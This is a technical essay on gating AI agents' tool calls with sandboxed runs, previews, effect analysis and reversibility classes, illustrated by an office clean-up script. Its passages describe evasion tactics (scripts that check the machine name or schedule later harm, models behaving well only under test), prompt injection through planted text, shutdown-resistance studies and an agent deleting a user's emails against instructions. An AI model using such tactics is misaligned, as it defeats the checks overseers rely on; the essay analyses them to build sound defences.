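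A positive quasi-option value doesn't by itself justify waiting. If the tidy database were worth only $8 by Monday, holding the script would gain $7.92, less than the $9.80 from running it today, so the manager should run it today. The quasi-option value would still be $7.92, because without the list the manager would not run the script on Monday. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, traced an error in an earlier paper to confusing the value of learning with the net benefit of waiting. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the correct rule, which is to act now only if the gain from acting now rather than never exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to act later without new information. In the $17 case, the manager should wait, because $9.80 is less than $10 plus $6.83.

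Investment theory has its own "option value", which comes from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. Fisher (1997) argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the two concepts were equivalent, but Traeger shows that they differ. The investment version measures what waiting adds to the best now-or-never choice, so it is $7.03 in the $17 case and zero in the $8 case. This version is more convenient for a gate, because the gate should hold the action whenever the value is positive.

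A sandboxed run provides information without waiting until Monday. At a 1% risk, sandboxing the script today gains $15.81 on average, only about a dollar less than holding it until Monday in the $17 case.

Some information comes only from acting, and the prospect of learning it favours some immediate action. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether there is enough to sell. A copy of the database can show what a clean-up script deletes, but only real customers can show how they react to an email, which is a reason to send a small batch first. The theory is less settled for decisions about how much to do, such as how many emails to send. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) notes that the case for delay is well established for all-or-nothing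 decisions, even when waiting is costly. Earlier papers had concluded that it often fails for decisions about how much to do. Narain and colleagues found that it holds widely for these too, except in two situations they consider unusual.

### Agents that calculate before they act

Several groups have recently built this calculation into agents. The CASEL rule, from Zhang and colleagues, selects one of six responses to a tool call: run it directly, verify it, sandbox it, ask the user to clarify, ask for approval, or abstain. The responses differ in how much computing they use, how many interruptions they cause, and how likely the call is to fail anyway. The rule considers one call at a time and picks the response with the lowest combined total of remaining risk, computing and interruptions.

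*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to deciding when an agent should question the user. The agent assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For each candidate question, it simulates the likely answers and estimates how much they would improve its final choice. It asks the best question only if the expected improvement exceeds the cost of asking. The main alternative, asking until the model's confidence passes a threshold, needed a new threshold for each task and each cost. The agent's method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

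The agent did worse when questions were expensive. In a guessing game at the highest cost tested, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored zero. If the probabilities are accurate, asking under this rule can't lower the average score, so the model probably overestimated the value of the answers. A gate that overestimates *s* would likewise overestimate the value of sandboxed runs and waste money on them. It would also treat clean runs as stronger evidence of safety than they are.

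Wang and colleagues tested their gate on ToolSandbox, a benchmark of simulated tools for tasks such as sending messages and changing phone settings. The gate spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed checking policy with the same inputs, and neither approved a harmful action. In a separate experiment, the researchers varied only the size of the possible loss. The gate checked none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium ones and 62.8% of the high ones, and it let no harmful high-loss action through. When the gate ignored the size of the loss, it let harmful actions through in 64.2% of the high-loss cases.

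On ToolSandbox, the gate allowed the action in only 44% of cases, including cases where the agent had first revised its plan. The gate also used the known reliability of each check, which an office manager would not have. On a second benchmark, AppWorld, it still saved 21% on checks compared with the fixed policy, but it let harmful actions through in 7.9% of cases.

Some designers skip the calculation. *ChainClaw* (2026) describes an agent that makes blockchain transactions, which are irreversible, and must simulate each one first. This rule makes sense when simulation uses few resources and most transactions are risky enough to justify it. For a very large transfer, though, a simulation that finds no problems may not be enough. ChainClaw adds a second automatic check and shows the user a plain-language preview before asking for a signature.

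### Only one outcome is ever observed

Measuring the value of a sandboxed run requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for agents that answer questions about images and can call tools, for instance to read small text. It defines the value of a tool call as the chance of a correct final answer if the agent makes the call, minus the chance if it skips the call. For any given call, a log records only the outcome of the choice the agent made.

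As a substitute, they made the agent commit to an answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. The answer changed from wrong to right in 11.8% of cases and from right to wrong in 9.9%. In the other 78.3%, the call did not change whether the answer was right. They then trained a small classifier to let through only the calls likely to correct a wrong answer, which cut the agent's token use by 31% to 36% with little or no loss of accuracy. The method undervalues calls that help only later, because it looks for an immediate change. Information can also do harm when its user trusts it too much, as in the 9.9% of cases where a right answer became wrong. Under the formula, a free test never makes the outcome worse on average, but this assumes the gate gives each result its proper weight.

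In a fully simulated environment, researchers can observe what happens after each possible action. *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) saved the state of ToolSandbox at 1,036 decision points and copied it once for each type of available action: asking the user, searching, making a reversible change, or making an irreversible one. The researchers let the agent continue from each copy and scored 3,115 outcomes for success, cost and unauthorised irreversible actions. A controller trained on these scores improved the agents' overall performance, but unauthorised irreversible actions became more common. When the researchers repeated the procedure three times, the best action changed at 345 of the 725 decision points that the runs had in common. A single run per action therefore doesn't reliably show which action is better on average.

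The office faces the one-branch problem whenever its gate blocks a script. The sandbox would flag 65 of 1,000 clean-up scripts, and none of those 65 would run on the real database. The company would find out about the four harmful scripts that got through if someone noticed that customers were missing. It would not know that 16 of the blocked scripts were harmful and 49 were harmless, so it could not calculate *s* or *f* from its own log. Having the manager examine all 65 flagged scripts at $5 each would cost $325, or about 33 cents for every script the gate handles.

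## What a sandboxed run can show about an action and the intent behind it

The calculation so far assumes that a sandboxed run exposes 80% of harmful clean-up scripts. In practice, the detection rate depends on the action, the sandbox and the kind of harm. A run might expose nearly every script that deletes the wrong rows but none of the payments that go to a fraudster.

### Effects, competence and intent

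Suppose the office runs the clean-up script on a copy of its customer database and the script deletes 212 accounts. The run directly shows this effect. If three of those accounts have open contracts, that is also some evidence about the agent's competence, since a careful agent would have checked for contracts before writing the script. But the list of deleted accounts doesn't show whether the agent intended to delete those three.

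The gate can decide on this one script from its effects alone. The script is fixed, so it will delete the same accounts as it did in the trial whether the agent was careless, deceived or hostile, provided the database hasn't changed since it was copied and the script doesn't behave differently on a copy. The system should therefore not let the agent change the script between the trial and the real run. The agent's competence and intent matter for choices it has yet to make, such as what to write in the next script, or which call to make next in a task where it picks each call after seeing the previous result.

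### When a result is evidence of intent

A result favours one explanation over another only if it is more probable under that explanation. The ratio of the two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio, and the odds after a test are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A flag is 16 times as probable for a harmful script as for a harmless one (80% against 5%), so it raises the odds of harm from 1:49 to 16:49, which is the 24.6% probability calculated earlier.

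The same arithmetic applies to intent. Suppose one script in 1,000 comes from an agent whose aims conflict with the user's. If such an agent damaged the copy as readily as the real database, and sandboxed runs flagged 80% of its scripts, a clean run would lower the probability of conflicting aims from 0.1% to about 0.02%. But if the agent behaved on the copy just as a well-meaning agent would, a clean run would be equally likely from either agent, and the probability would still be 0.1% after 500 clean runs.

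*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states formally that if two hypotheses about an agent's aims predict the same observable behaviour in a test, no rule based on that behaviour can tell them apart, even if they predict very different behaviour elsewhere. To show that a real model can fit this description, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to comply when the prompt openly signalled a test and to behave differently when the signal was only implicit. Because the model was trained to do this, the result shows that such behaviour is possible but is little evidence of how common it is. Tests can still catch violations that occur during them.

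A bad result is weak evidence of intent too, because careless agents also produce bad results. In the running example, the sandbox flags 6.5% of all scripts. Even if it flagged 80% of the scripts from agents with conflicting aims, those agents would account for only about 1.2% of the flags. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of reported incidents, notes that an agent that deletes files unasked may be pursuing a different goal, or may have misunderstood or forgotten its instructions. The study's classifier labels unclear cases as ordinary errors. That default will be harder to defend as models get better at following instructions.

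A more informative test changes a condition for which the competing explanations predict different results. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a test environment in which models had resisted being shut down. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting when the researchers told it explicitly that complying with a shutdown took priority over the task. We would expect that result if the model had been confused about priorities, but not if it wanted to survive, unless it was hiding that wish.

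In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) propose such tests as the standard for any claim about why an agent acted as it did. The researcher pauses a session partway through, changes only the history the agent sees, and lets each version continue. The office could restart the clean-up from the same point with and without a sentence protecting accounts with open contracts. If the agent deletes those accounts only when the sentence is missing, the vague request is the likelier cause. Language models vary from run to run, so the office would need to run each version several times.

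### Conditions for an informative run

A clean run is reassuring only if the harm would have appeared in it. The harm must be a change that the sandbox can represent, such as a missing row, and must not depend on a later trigger or on how people or systems outside respond. The agent must also act as it would outside the sandbox. The table applies these conditions to the clean-up script and two other actions an office agent might propose.

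| Condition | Clean-up script | Email to a customer | Payment to a new payee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sandbox can represent the harm | Yes, as missing rows | Partly: a wrong recipient or attachment, but not a customer's anger | Partly: the amount and the balance, but not who owns the account |
| The harm does not depend on outsiders | Usually, unless the deletion sends messages to other systems | Often fails | Fails |
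| The harm does not wait for a trigger | Usually, unless the script schedules a later job | Often fails: a lost renewal comes months later | Fails: the fraud surfaces when the real supplier asks for its money |
| The agent acts as it would outside | Yes, if the script is fixed | Yes for one finished email, doubtful for a long exchange | Yes for one finished payment |

A sandboxed payment of $3,000 would show the money leaving the company's account and arriving at the account number on the invoice. The result would be the same whether the supplier or a fraudster owned that account, so the likelihood ratio for fraud is 1 and the run provides no evidence either way. Phoning the supplier on a number the office already had would be a much better test, because the supplier could confirm whether the account is theirs.

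A sandboxed run can detect only some of the ways an email might do harm. Suppose half of all harmful emails have the wrong recipient or attachment, and the other half are badly judged. A run that caught all of the first kind and none of the second would have a 50% detection rate. With the other figures from the running example, that would still justify a run at a 2% risk, though a clean result would give no information about the email's tone.

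Irreversible actions are often the hardest to rehearse. A payment or an email is hard to take back because it affects people and systems that the company doesn't control. For the same reason, the company can't copy those people and systems into a sandbox. High losses therefore tend to come with low detection rates. If a harmful payment costs $5,000 and a run exposes 20% of harmful payments, with the other figures unchanged, a run is worth its cost only when *p* is between 0.20% and 0.45%. At a 2% risk, the gate should block the payment or ask a person. Deletion is a partial exception, because the database copy made for a sandboxed run also serves as a backup.

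### What a run shows of each source of harm

A sandbox that faithfully copies the real system exposes most of an agent's mistakes, but a person or program still has to recognise them. A program can flag any deleted account with an open contract or a recent invoice, but only the manager, reading the 212 names, would recognise a customer who has been silent but is about to renew.

A mistake can also stay hidden because the trial went wrong. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) discusses "security by incompetence", in which an agent appears safe because it can't complete the harmful act. Similarly, the clean-up script may stop on the copy because it lacks a permission that it has on the real database. The copy is then undamaged, but that is no reason to allow the script. The gate should count a run as clean only if the script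 finished.

Ordinary pressures may cause more overreach than attacks. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) gives further figures from Zhang, Li and colleagues' benchmark. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under malicious injection. These aren't everyday rates, but they suggest that sandboxed runs can reveal plenty of overreach even in an office without attackers.

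How much a sandboxed run can show about prompt injection depends largely on when the agent reads the planted text. If the agent read a poisoned notes field before writing the script, the harmful code is already in the script. A script that sends the customer list to a stranger will also try to connect from the sandbox, and the operator can log the attempt even with the network off. If the agent reads the planted text during the trial, the run can reveal the attack only if the sandbox's copy of the data contains that text. Testing on fake data, which Anthropic recommends for unvetted remote tools, protects the real records but also removes any instructions planted in them. A script that fetches a web page may receive different text an hour after the trial. A flag in any of these cases reveals little about the agent's own aims, because the harmful aims came from the attacker.

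An agent with conflicting aims is harder to assess than one that makes mistakes. If it writes a plainly destructive script, a sandboxed run will show the destruction, as it would for a mistake. But the agent could write a script that checks the machine's name before deleting anything, or one that schedules a job for next month. In a task with several steps, an agent that recognised the trial could behave well until it was over. A clean run can therefore be good evidence about a short script that the operator can read, but poor evidence about the agent that wrote it.

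### Dry runs and previews

A dry run reports only the effects that the tool's supplier built it to report. For the clean-up, it might list the customers to be deleted but leave out the invoices that the database deletes along with them.

*Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Ef* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues) describes a Linux command, ef, that obtains a fuller list of a program's changes by running it. The program can read the computer's ordinary files, but ef diverts whatever the program writes to a temporary folder, then lists the changes and asks the user whether to apply them. In one example, a language model suggests a command to delete the folder that contains a script. If run from the wrong place, the command would delete every file the user can change. With ef, the user sees a list of the files that would be deleted, beginning with family photographs, and can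 discard the changes.

On five scripts generated by ChatGPT, ef took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long as an ordinary run, so the delay would usually be small. ef can cut off the network, but it can't preview what a remote service would do. Its developers designed it to guard against accidents, not against programs that try to get around it.

For file changes, such a list is much more useful than an ordinary permission prompt. Zhong, Liao and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. They explain in their *Study breakdown* that people answering a prompt approve the text of a command without seeing what it will do, because long scripts and chained commands hide the effect.

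### Language models that imitate tools

When no copy of a tool exists, a language model can simulate the tool. ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues released in 2023, was an early system that did this. Li and colleagues report that even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of ToolEmu's cases, and that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified were real risks. The 68.8% covers only the failures ToolEmu flagged, so it doesn't measure how many it missed. It would also fall in an office where only 2% of actions are harmful, because false alarms would make up more of the flags.

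*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) later measured how accurately models imitate a system. Seven models received the system's current state, a tool call and the tool's code, and had to predict the reply and every resulting change. When the call changed nothing, the models were right at least 99% of the time. When it did change something, they got the whole new state right in only 10% to 23% of cases. With exactly five changes, no model was right more than 4% of the time.

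The scoring was strict, since one unpredictable timestamp made an answer wrong. The researchers had also turned off the models' extended reasoning. A more worrying problem for a gate is that the replies often looked right even when the state was wrong. On calls with three or more changes, four of the models still gave a reply that exactly matched the real one in 50% to 64% of the cases where they got the state wrong. A simulated database could correctly answer "212 rows deleted" but be wrong about which rows, and the manager needs to know which ones.

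Researchers have also moved towards running real tools in isolation. *AgentCanary* (2026) uses containers with working files and programs, plus local stand-ins for mail and web services, so it can observe half-finished operations and attempts to recover from errors. Li and colleagues contrast ToolEmu's 23.9% with OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark with real tools in containers, where agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of vulnerable tasks. The tasks and models differ, so realism can explain only part of that gap. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework of simulated environments, acknowledges that such environments can't fully reproduce ambiguous situations, unreliable tools or the pressure to finish a task. Simulation is still an easy way to see which calls an agent would attempt, but it is poorly suited to finding out what a complicated call would do.

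### Forked copies

Running a database script on a forked copy (a duplicate of the real system) shows most fully what the script does, though the copy can still differ from the original. *BunshinRL* (2026) points out that copying only the files misses what running programs hold in memory.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored snapshots of 24 states from an agent benchmark whose tools failed at random. The restored copies matched the originals by checksum, but they diverged from the live run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time, because the snapshots had left out the position of the random-number generator. Copies of the same state always agreed with one another, so only a comparison with the live run could reveal the difference. The divergence never changed the final score, and it disappeared once the snapshots included the generator's position.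 An office that relies on a copy should occasionally run the same harmless change on both systems and compare the results.

Another limit is that operators can copy only the systems they control. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that updates a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Restoring the local snapshot removes the report but leaves the database altered. The prototype in *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) isolates only files. A complete version would also queue outgoing requests until somebody accepted the trial.

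### Effect analysis

An operator can also learn about a tool's effects by reading its code. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed at Brown University that does this automatically. An analyser examines every path the code could take and lists the possible effects, such as writing a file or sending data over the network. Before each call, the gate compares that list with the user's policy.

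Because the analysis covers every path through the tool's code, it can find an effect that a single trial run would not trigger. In the paper's example, a tool described as writing a file also reports its use to an outside server. But the analysis can't determine which file a particular call will name, so on its own it must reject any tool that might write to the wrong place. The Brown design therefore has the tool's developer wrap each effect in a small sandbox that checks the actual file or address when the effect runs. The analyser confirms that every effect has a wrapper.

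The trial covered three scenarios, each in an acceptable and an unacceptable version. Code analysis alone blocked all three unacceptable versions, but also one acceptable version. A single sandbox around the whole tool server blocked one acceptable version and allowed two unacceptable ones. The combination of code analysis and sandboxing blocked all three unacceptable versions and allowed all three acceptable ones. The trial was small and used ready-made policies.

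The analysis can't trace what happens inside databases, web services or shell commands. For the clean-up script, it would show that the tool writes to a database, which the manager already knows. Running the script on a forked copy would show which customers it removes, and the script could be checked separately for scheduled jobs and outside connections.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave the open-source agent OpenClaw access to her real email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. On the real one, the agent trashed or archived hundreds of emails without approval. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's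 posts and describes a screenshot in which she tells the agent to stop three times in three minutes while it carries on. She had to run to her computer to stop it.

According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software around the model replaces older parts of a session with a summary to save space. The summary left out her instruction. She wasn't certain this was the whole cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find and might have missed one.

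An experiment supports her account of the mechanism. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, and later asked them to do something that would break it. No model broke the rule while the full session was in view. After the session was compacted into a summary, they broke it in 30% of cases. Across Chen's compaction tests, including some in which an attacker tried to remove the rule, the violation rate was zero when the rule survived in the summary and 38% when it didn't. With one model, Chen removed the rule from a summary by hand, and violations rose to 60%. Putting it back returned them to zero.

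Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agent recognised the test inbox as a test or was hiding anything. The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so an agent that would lose the instruction during compaction behaved the same there as one that would keep it. A clean run therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1 for this failure, and weeks of clean runs added no evidence. When asked afterwards, the agent said that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. This is weak evidence, because a model that had lost the instruction and was then reminded of it might well say the same thing.

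Testing on a full-size copy of the inbox would probably have exposed the problem, and the deletions would have affected only the copy. The office should likewise test its agent on a copy of the whole customer database and let the session run as long as a real one. Chen also tried restoring the rule word for word after every compaction. This used about 47 tokens, or a few dozen words, and brought violations back to zero in the main experiment, though Chen found conditions in which it still fails.

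## Estimating whether a tool call can be reversed

Sandboxed runs lower the chance that a harmful action goes ahead, and expected loss also falls if someone can reverse the action afterwards. The $1,000 loss in the running example assumes that the office has no prepared way to recover the deleted records, so staff would piece them together by hand and lose some. If the office had a copy made a minute before the deletion, a mistake would cost far less, and the gate could allow scripts that it now has to test or block.

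### Classes of reversibility

An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state exactly, compensable if someone can offset the harm at a cost, and irreversible if neither is possible. Renaming a file is normally reversible. A flight booking is compensable if the airline will cancel it for a fee. Sending a customer list to a stranger is irreversible once the stranger has read it.

Compensation comes from databases. A database usually groups changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. This works badly for a job that lasts hours, because other users may have to wait for the data it is using. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a long job divided into short transactions that each take effect at once. Every step has a compensating transaction meant to undo it. If the fifth step fails, the system runs the compensating transactions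 for the first four. By then, other people may have acted on the results of those steps. Cancelling a hotel booking frees the room, but doesn't help the traveller who was told an hour earlier that the hotel was full. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz later described compensation as a range, with ordinary undo at one end and special-purpose transactions for a single application at the other.

Research on automated planning uses a stricter definition. An action is reversible if some sequence of further actions leads back to the earlier state, as *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recounts. That sequence may work from some states and not others. For example, the office can re-enter a deleted customer under the old account number only if nobody has reused the number. Other researchers have built software that learns reversibility from experience. One method trains a model to tell which of two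 situations came first. If the model can do so easily, the change from the first to the second is probably hard to reverse.

Work on AI agents mostly follows the database classes. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) adds a class for actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. It calls these actions idempotent, which is confusing because the word normally describes any action that has the same effect whether it is done once or twice, including deleting a file. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five classes and suggests a policy for each.

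| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act |
| R1, restorable | Exact restoration, within the agent's own authority | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
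| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Never act alone |

The fourth row covers cases that a simple split between reversible and irreversible actions would hide. PocketOS got its database back only because its hosting company could recover it, and an operator who counted on that beforehand would have been relying on a favour from the company.

### What exact restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the actor must already have the authority to write it back without another person's help, and outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

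The clean-up script could fail any of these. Last night's backup doesn't contain a customer who signed up this morning. The agent may have permission to delete records but not to restore a backup. If the database automatically emails customers whose accounts close, restoring the rows won't recall the emails telling 212 people that they are no longer customers.

Waghmare and Sufi classify deliberate disclosure as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. They set aside incidental notifications, such as the account-closure email, and classify the call by whether someone can restore the data. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counts every notification may assign a stricter class. To estimate *L*, the office should count the emails, because it will have to deal with confused customers whatever the call's class.

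Sometimes it doesn't matter if undoing an action fails to restore the exact original state. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, creating and then deleting a table in the SQLite database system left behind an empty internal table. Strictly, this makes the action compensable rather than exactly reversible, though few users would notice the difference.

### Estimating reversibility before a call runs

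The operator should first list everything the call will change, including messages, scheduled jobs and copies in other systems. The Model Context Protocol's tool labels help a little, but they were not designed to show whether a call can be reversed. The protocol defines a "destructive" tool as one that removes or overwrites something rather than adding to it, so a tool that sends email could correctly be labelled "not destructive". Only the label for reaching outside systems would suggest a problem. The label for calls that are safe to repeat can apply to deleting a customer, because a second deletion changes nothing further. No label describes how to reverse a call, who may do so, what it costs or how long the option lasts.

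The labels also describe the tool, not the particular call, so the gate has to check the call's arguments. The same database tool may read a row or delete a table. A query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading, can still call a function that changes data. Waghmare and Sufi therefore recommend rules that recognise a narrow form known to be safe, rather than rules that look for dangerous words. In their system, a call that matches no rule of this kind keeps the stricter class. Arguments are easy to overlook. An AI assistant in their study rated a browser's search tool as having no effect because it missed an option to write the results to a file.

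Next, the operator identifies a recovery route for each effect and checks who can use it and until when. Having a command called "undo" or "rollback" doesn't guarantee that a change can be reversed. Waghmare and Sufi tested a database tool that made each change permanent before returning its result, so a later rollback command had nothing to reverse. If the office keeps backups for seven days, a deleted customer record can be restored only within those seven days. That period will probably have passed if the customer only gets in touch at renewal time.

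The office should then rehearse the recovery on a copy, as the next experiments show. If any of these questions has no answer, it should assume the action is irreversible and use the full loss in the calculation. The gate can still allow an irreversible action if *p* is low enough.

### Recovery after other people have made changes

Waghmare and Sufi ran small recovery tests, including cases where someone else changed the same file or database after the agent acted. In the file tests, a colleague edited a text file after the agent had edited it. Restoring the saved original removed the agent's edit but erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. A more careful procedure compared the original, the agent's version and the current version. When the two edits were in separate paragraphs, it removed the agent's and kept the colleague's. When both had changed the same line, it left the file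 unchanged for a person to resolve.

In a database test, the agent created a table and somebody else added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo this also deleted the row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a check that compared only the states before and after would have counted the recovery as a success. In Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code, the usual command for undoing the latest saved change removed a colleague's newer change from the project's history and left the agent's change in place.

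The safest database procedure saved the old value of a row and restored it only if the row still contained what the agent had written. It worked even when somebody had since changed a different row. The office could do the same by restoring only the deleted accounts and skipping any that staff have re-entered by hand. Restoring the whole database on Thursday to undo Monday's clean-up would erase three days of orders.

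Recovery can also depend on details that can't be inferred from a tool's name. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing an unsaved draft, reopening the tab restored plain text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three restored text in a richer editor. These tests show ways recovery can fail, but they used two to four versions of each case, chosen to probe particular claims, so they don't measure how often it fails.

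### Including recovery in the expected loss

Let *r* be the chance that the office successfully reverses a harmful action. It equals the chance that someone notices the error in time, multiplied by the chance that recovery then works. The loss from allowing a harmful action becomes

*L* = *r* × recovery cost + (1 − *r*) × full loss.

The recovery cost should include any harm done before recovery, such as customers who can't log in for an hour. Suppose recovery costs $50, the full loss is $1,000, and restoring the deleted accounts works 90% of the time. If someone always notices a bad deletion in time, *r* is 0.9 and *L* is $145. If someone notices only 60% of the time, *r* is 0.54 and *L* is $487. The table shows the effect on the clean-up script, with a 2% risk and the same sandbox as before. Blocking the script still loses $19.60.

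| *r* | *L* | Break-even *p* | Loss if allowed | Loss if sandboxed | Range of *p* in which a run pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 1.96% | $20.00 | $5.98 | 0.25% to 8.2% |
| 0.54 | $487 | 3.9% | $9.74 | $3.93 | 0.51% to 15.5% |
| 0.9 | $145 | 12.1% | $2.90 | $2.56 | 1.7% to 37.5% |

Even the less reliable recovery would justify allowing the script if the office had no sandbox. With the more reliable recovery, a sandboxed run saves only 34 cents, and once *r* passes about 92%, the gate should allow the script without a test. Recovery can therefore largely replace testing for actions that the office can reliably reverse. The formula leaves out the $50 spent on recoveries that fail, but including it would add only a few dollars to *L* here.

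The last two rows differ only because a backup is of little use if it expires before anyone notices the mistake. The office could keep backups longer or send the manager a list of deleted accounts the same evening. Either would raise *r* without changing the agent.

A sandboxed run and a later inspection may well miss the same errors. If a program compares deleted accounts with unpaid invoices, first on the copy and then on the real database, both times it will miss the silent customer who is about to renew. The 20% of harmful scripts that pass the sandbox would each cost the full $1,000 if none of them were noticed in time, even though *r* averages 0.54 over all harmful scripts. The loss from sandboxing would then be $5.98 instead of $3.93. This is still less than the $9.74 from allowing the script untested, but the operator should not count the same check as two separate protections.

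Recovery costs also rise with time. If the office could recover only by restoring the whole database and re-entering several days of orders, at a cost of $600, then *L* would be $784 at *r* = 0.54, and the break-even probability would fall to 2.5%.

There is little published evidence on how often recovery works. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, calls rollback "the rarest capability" of agents that keep information between sessions. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that marks each action as reversible, compensable or irreversible and carries out the recovery itself. It restored the protected earlier state in four of the six trials that required it. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 96%. An office can get better evidence by rehearsing its own recovery.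 It would need 29 successes in a row to be 95% confident that recovery works at least 90% of the time, which is feasible if a program can run the rehearsals on copies.

### How consistently tools can be classified

Waghmare and Sufi used AI assistance to compile a registry of 536 tools from 20 suppliers' servers. They labelled 333 tools as having no effect. Of the 203 that could change something, they labelled 115 irreversible and 31 restorable.

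They then translated the Model Context Protocol's labels into their own classes for the 481 tools that they could compare. The translated labels differed from the registry's classes for 118 tools (24.5%) and were stricter for 85 of these and more lenient for 33. In 20 cases, the labels would have allowed a call without approval when the registry required approval. These included ten tools that their suppliers marked as read-only and the registry marked as irreversible. The translation can never produce the class "compensable", because the labels contain no information about compensation.

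Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and gave 148 ratings, of which 75 matched the registry and 67 were stricter. Sufi agreed with 28 of the 34 "no effect" labels but only one of the 31 "restorable" labels, moving 15 of those tools to "compensable", 10 to "hard to recover" and 5 to "irreversible". Many differences came from assumptions about who could perform the recovery and whether outsiders might see the change. The registry is itself a draft, so these disagreements don't show which side was right. Sufi is also a co-author and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them, so the review is weak evidence about how often independent reviewers would agree. Still, an operator should be most suspicious of the "restorable" label, because it is the one that lets an agent change things without asking.

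Agents seem to use irreversible tools rarely, though such tools may be common. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls from its customers' agents and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A Claude model judged each call separately, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people usually keep earlier versions of their work. An office agent that writes to customers all day would have a much higher share of irreversible calls.

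For the same reason, a list of tools is a poor guide to what a task will involve. Zhai and colleagues define a task's reversibility ratio as the share of its available tools that are reversible or read-only. They use this ratio to infer a minimum number of actions that will be hard to undo. The inference works only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often. An agent with one payment tool and three search tools has a ratio of 75%, whether it makes one payment a month or fifty a day.

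### Gates that act on reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi tested a gate based on their classes by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from two benchmarks. The gate pauses for approval before any call in class R2 or above. Once the agent has read any data in a session, the gate also treats every call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list.

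Attackers achieved their goal in 47 of the runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of these to a particular action. Their gate would have paused all 29, while a simpler gate that asks before every change would have paused 18. All 11 extra cases depended on treating a web request as a possible leak, because an agent can put stolen data into the address it requests. The gate would have paused these cases because it tracks the session, not because of the classes themselves.

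The classes did not reduce interruptions either. In 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have paused 1,904 times and the simpler one 1,895 times. That is more than one call in five, and people who see that many prompts tend to stop reading them. Letting the gate back up a private file before an agent added to it removed only one of those pauses, and 14 from runs under attack. A replay can't show what the agent or the user would have done after a pause.

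Kang and colleagues' system, POLAR, goes further by checking before each call whether it could be undone. For every tool that changes data, a person first writes down which other tools can reverse or offset its effects, how confident they are in this, and what would be lost in the process, such as a cancellation fee. POLAR searches these entries for a sequence that would undo the proposed call, using the information it has about the current state. Each step gets a score from 0 to 1, and the lowest becomes the score for the whole sequence. POLAR blocks the call if it finds no sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

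This score can't replace *r*. It combines the author's confidence with the size of the loss, so an unreliable reversal and a reliable one with a high fee can receive the same score. Scoring a sequence by its weakest step also ignores how failures accumulate. If each of three steps had an independent 90% chance of working, the whole sequence would work about 73% of the time, but its weakest step would still be 90%. POLAR doesn't run the sequence to check that it works.

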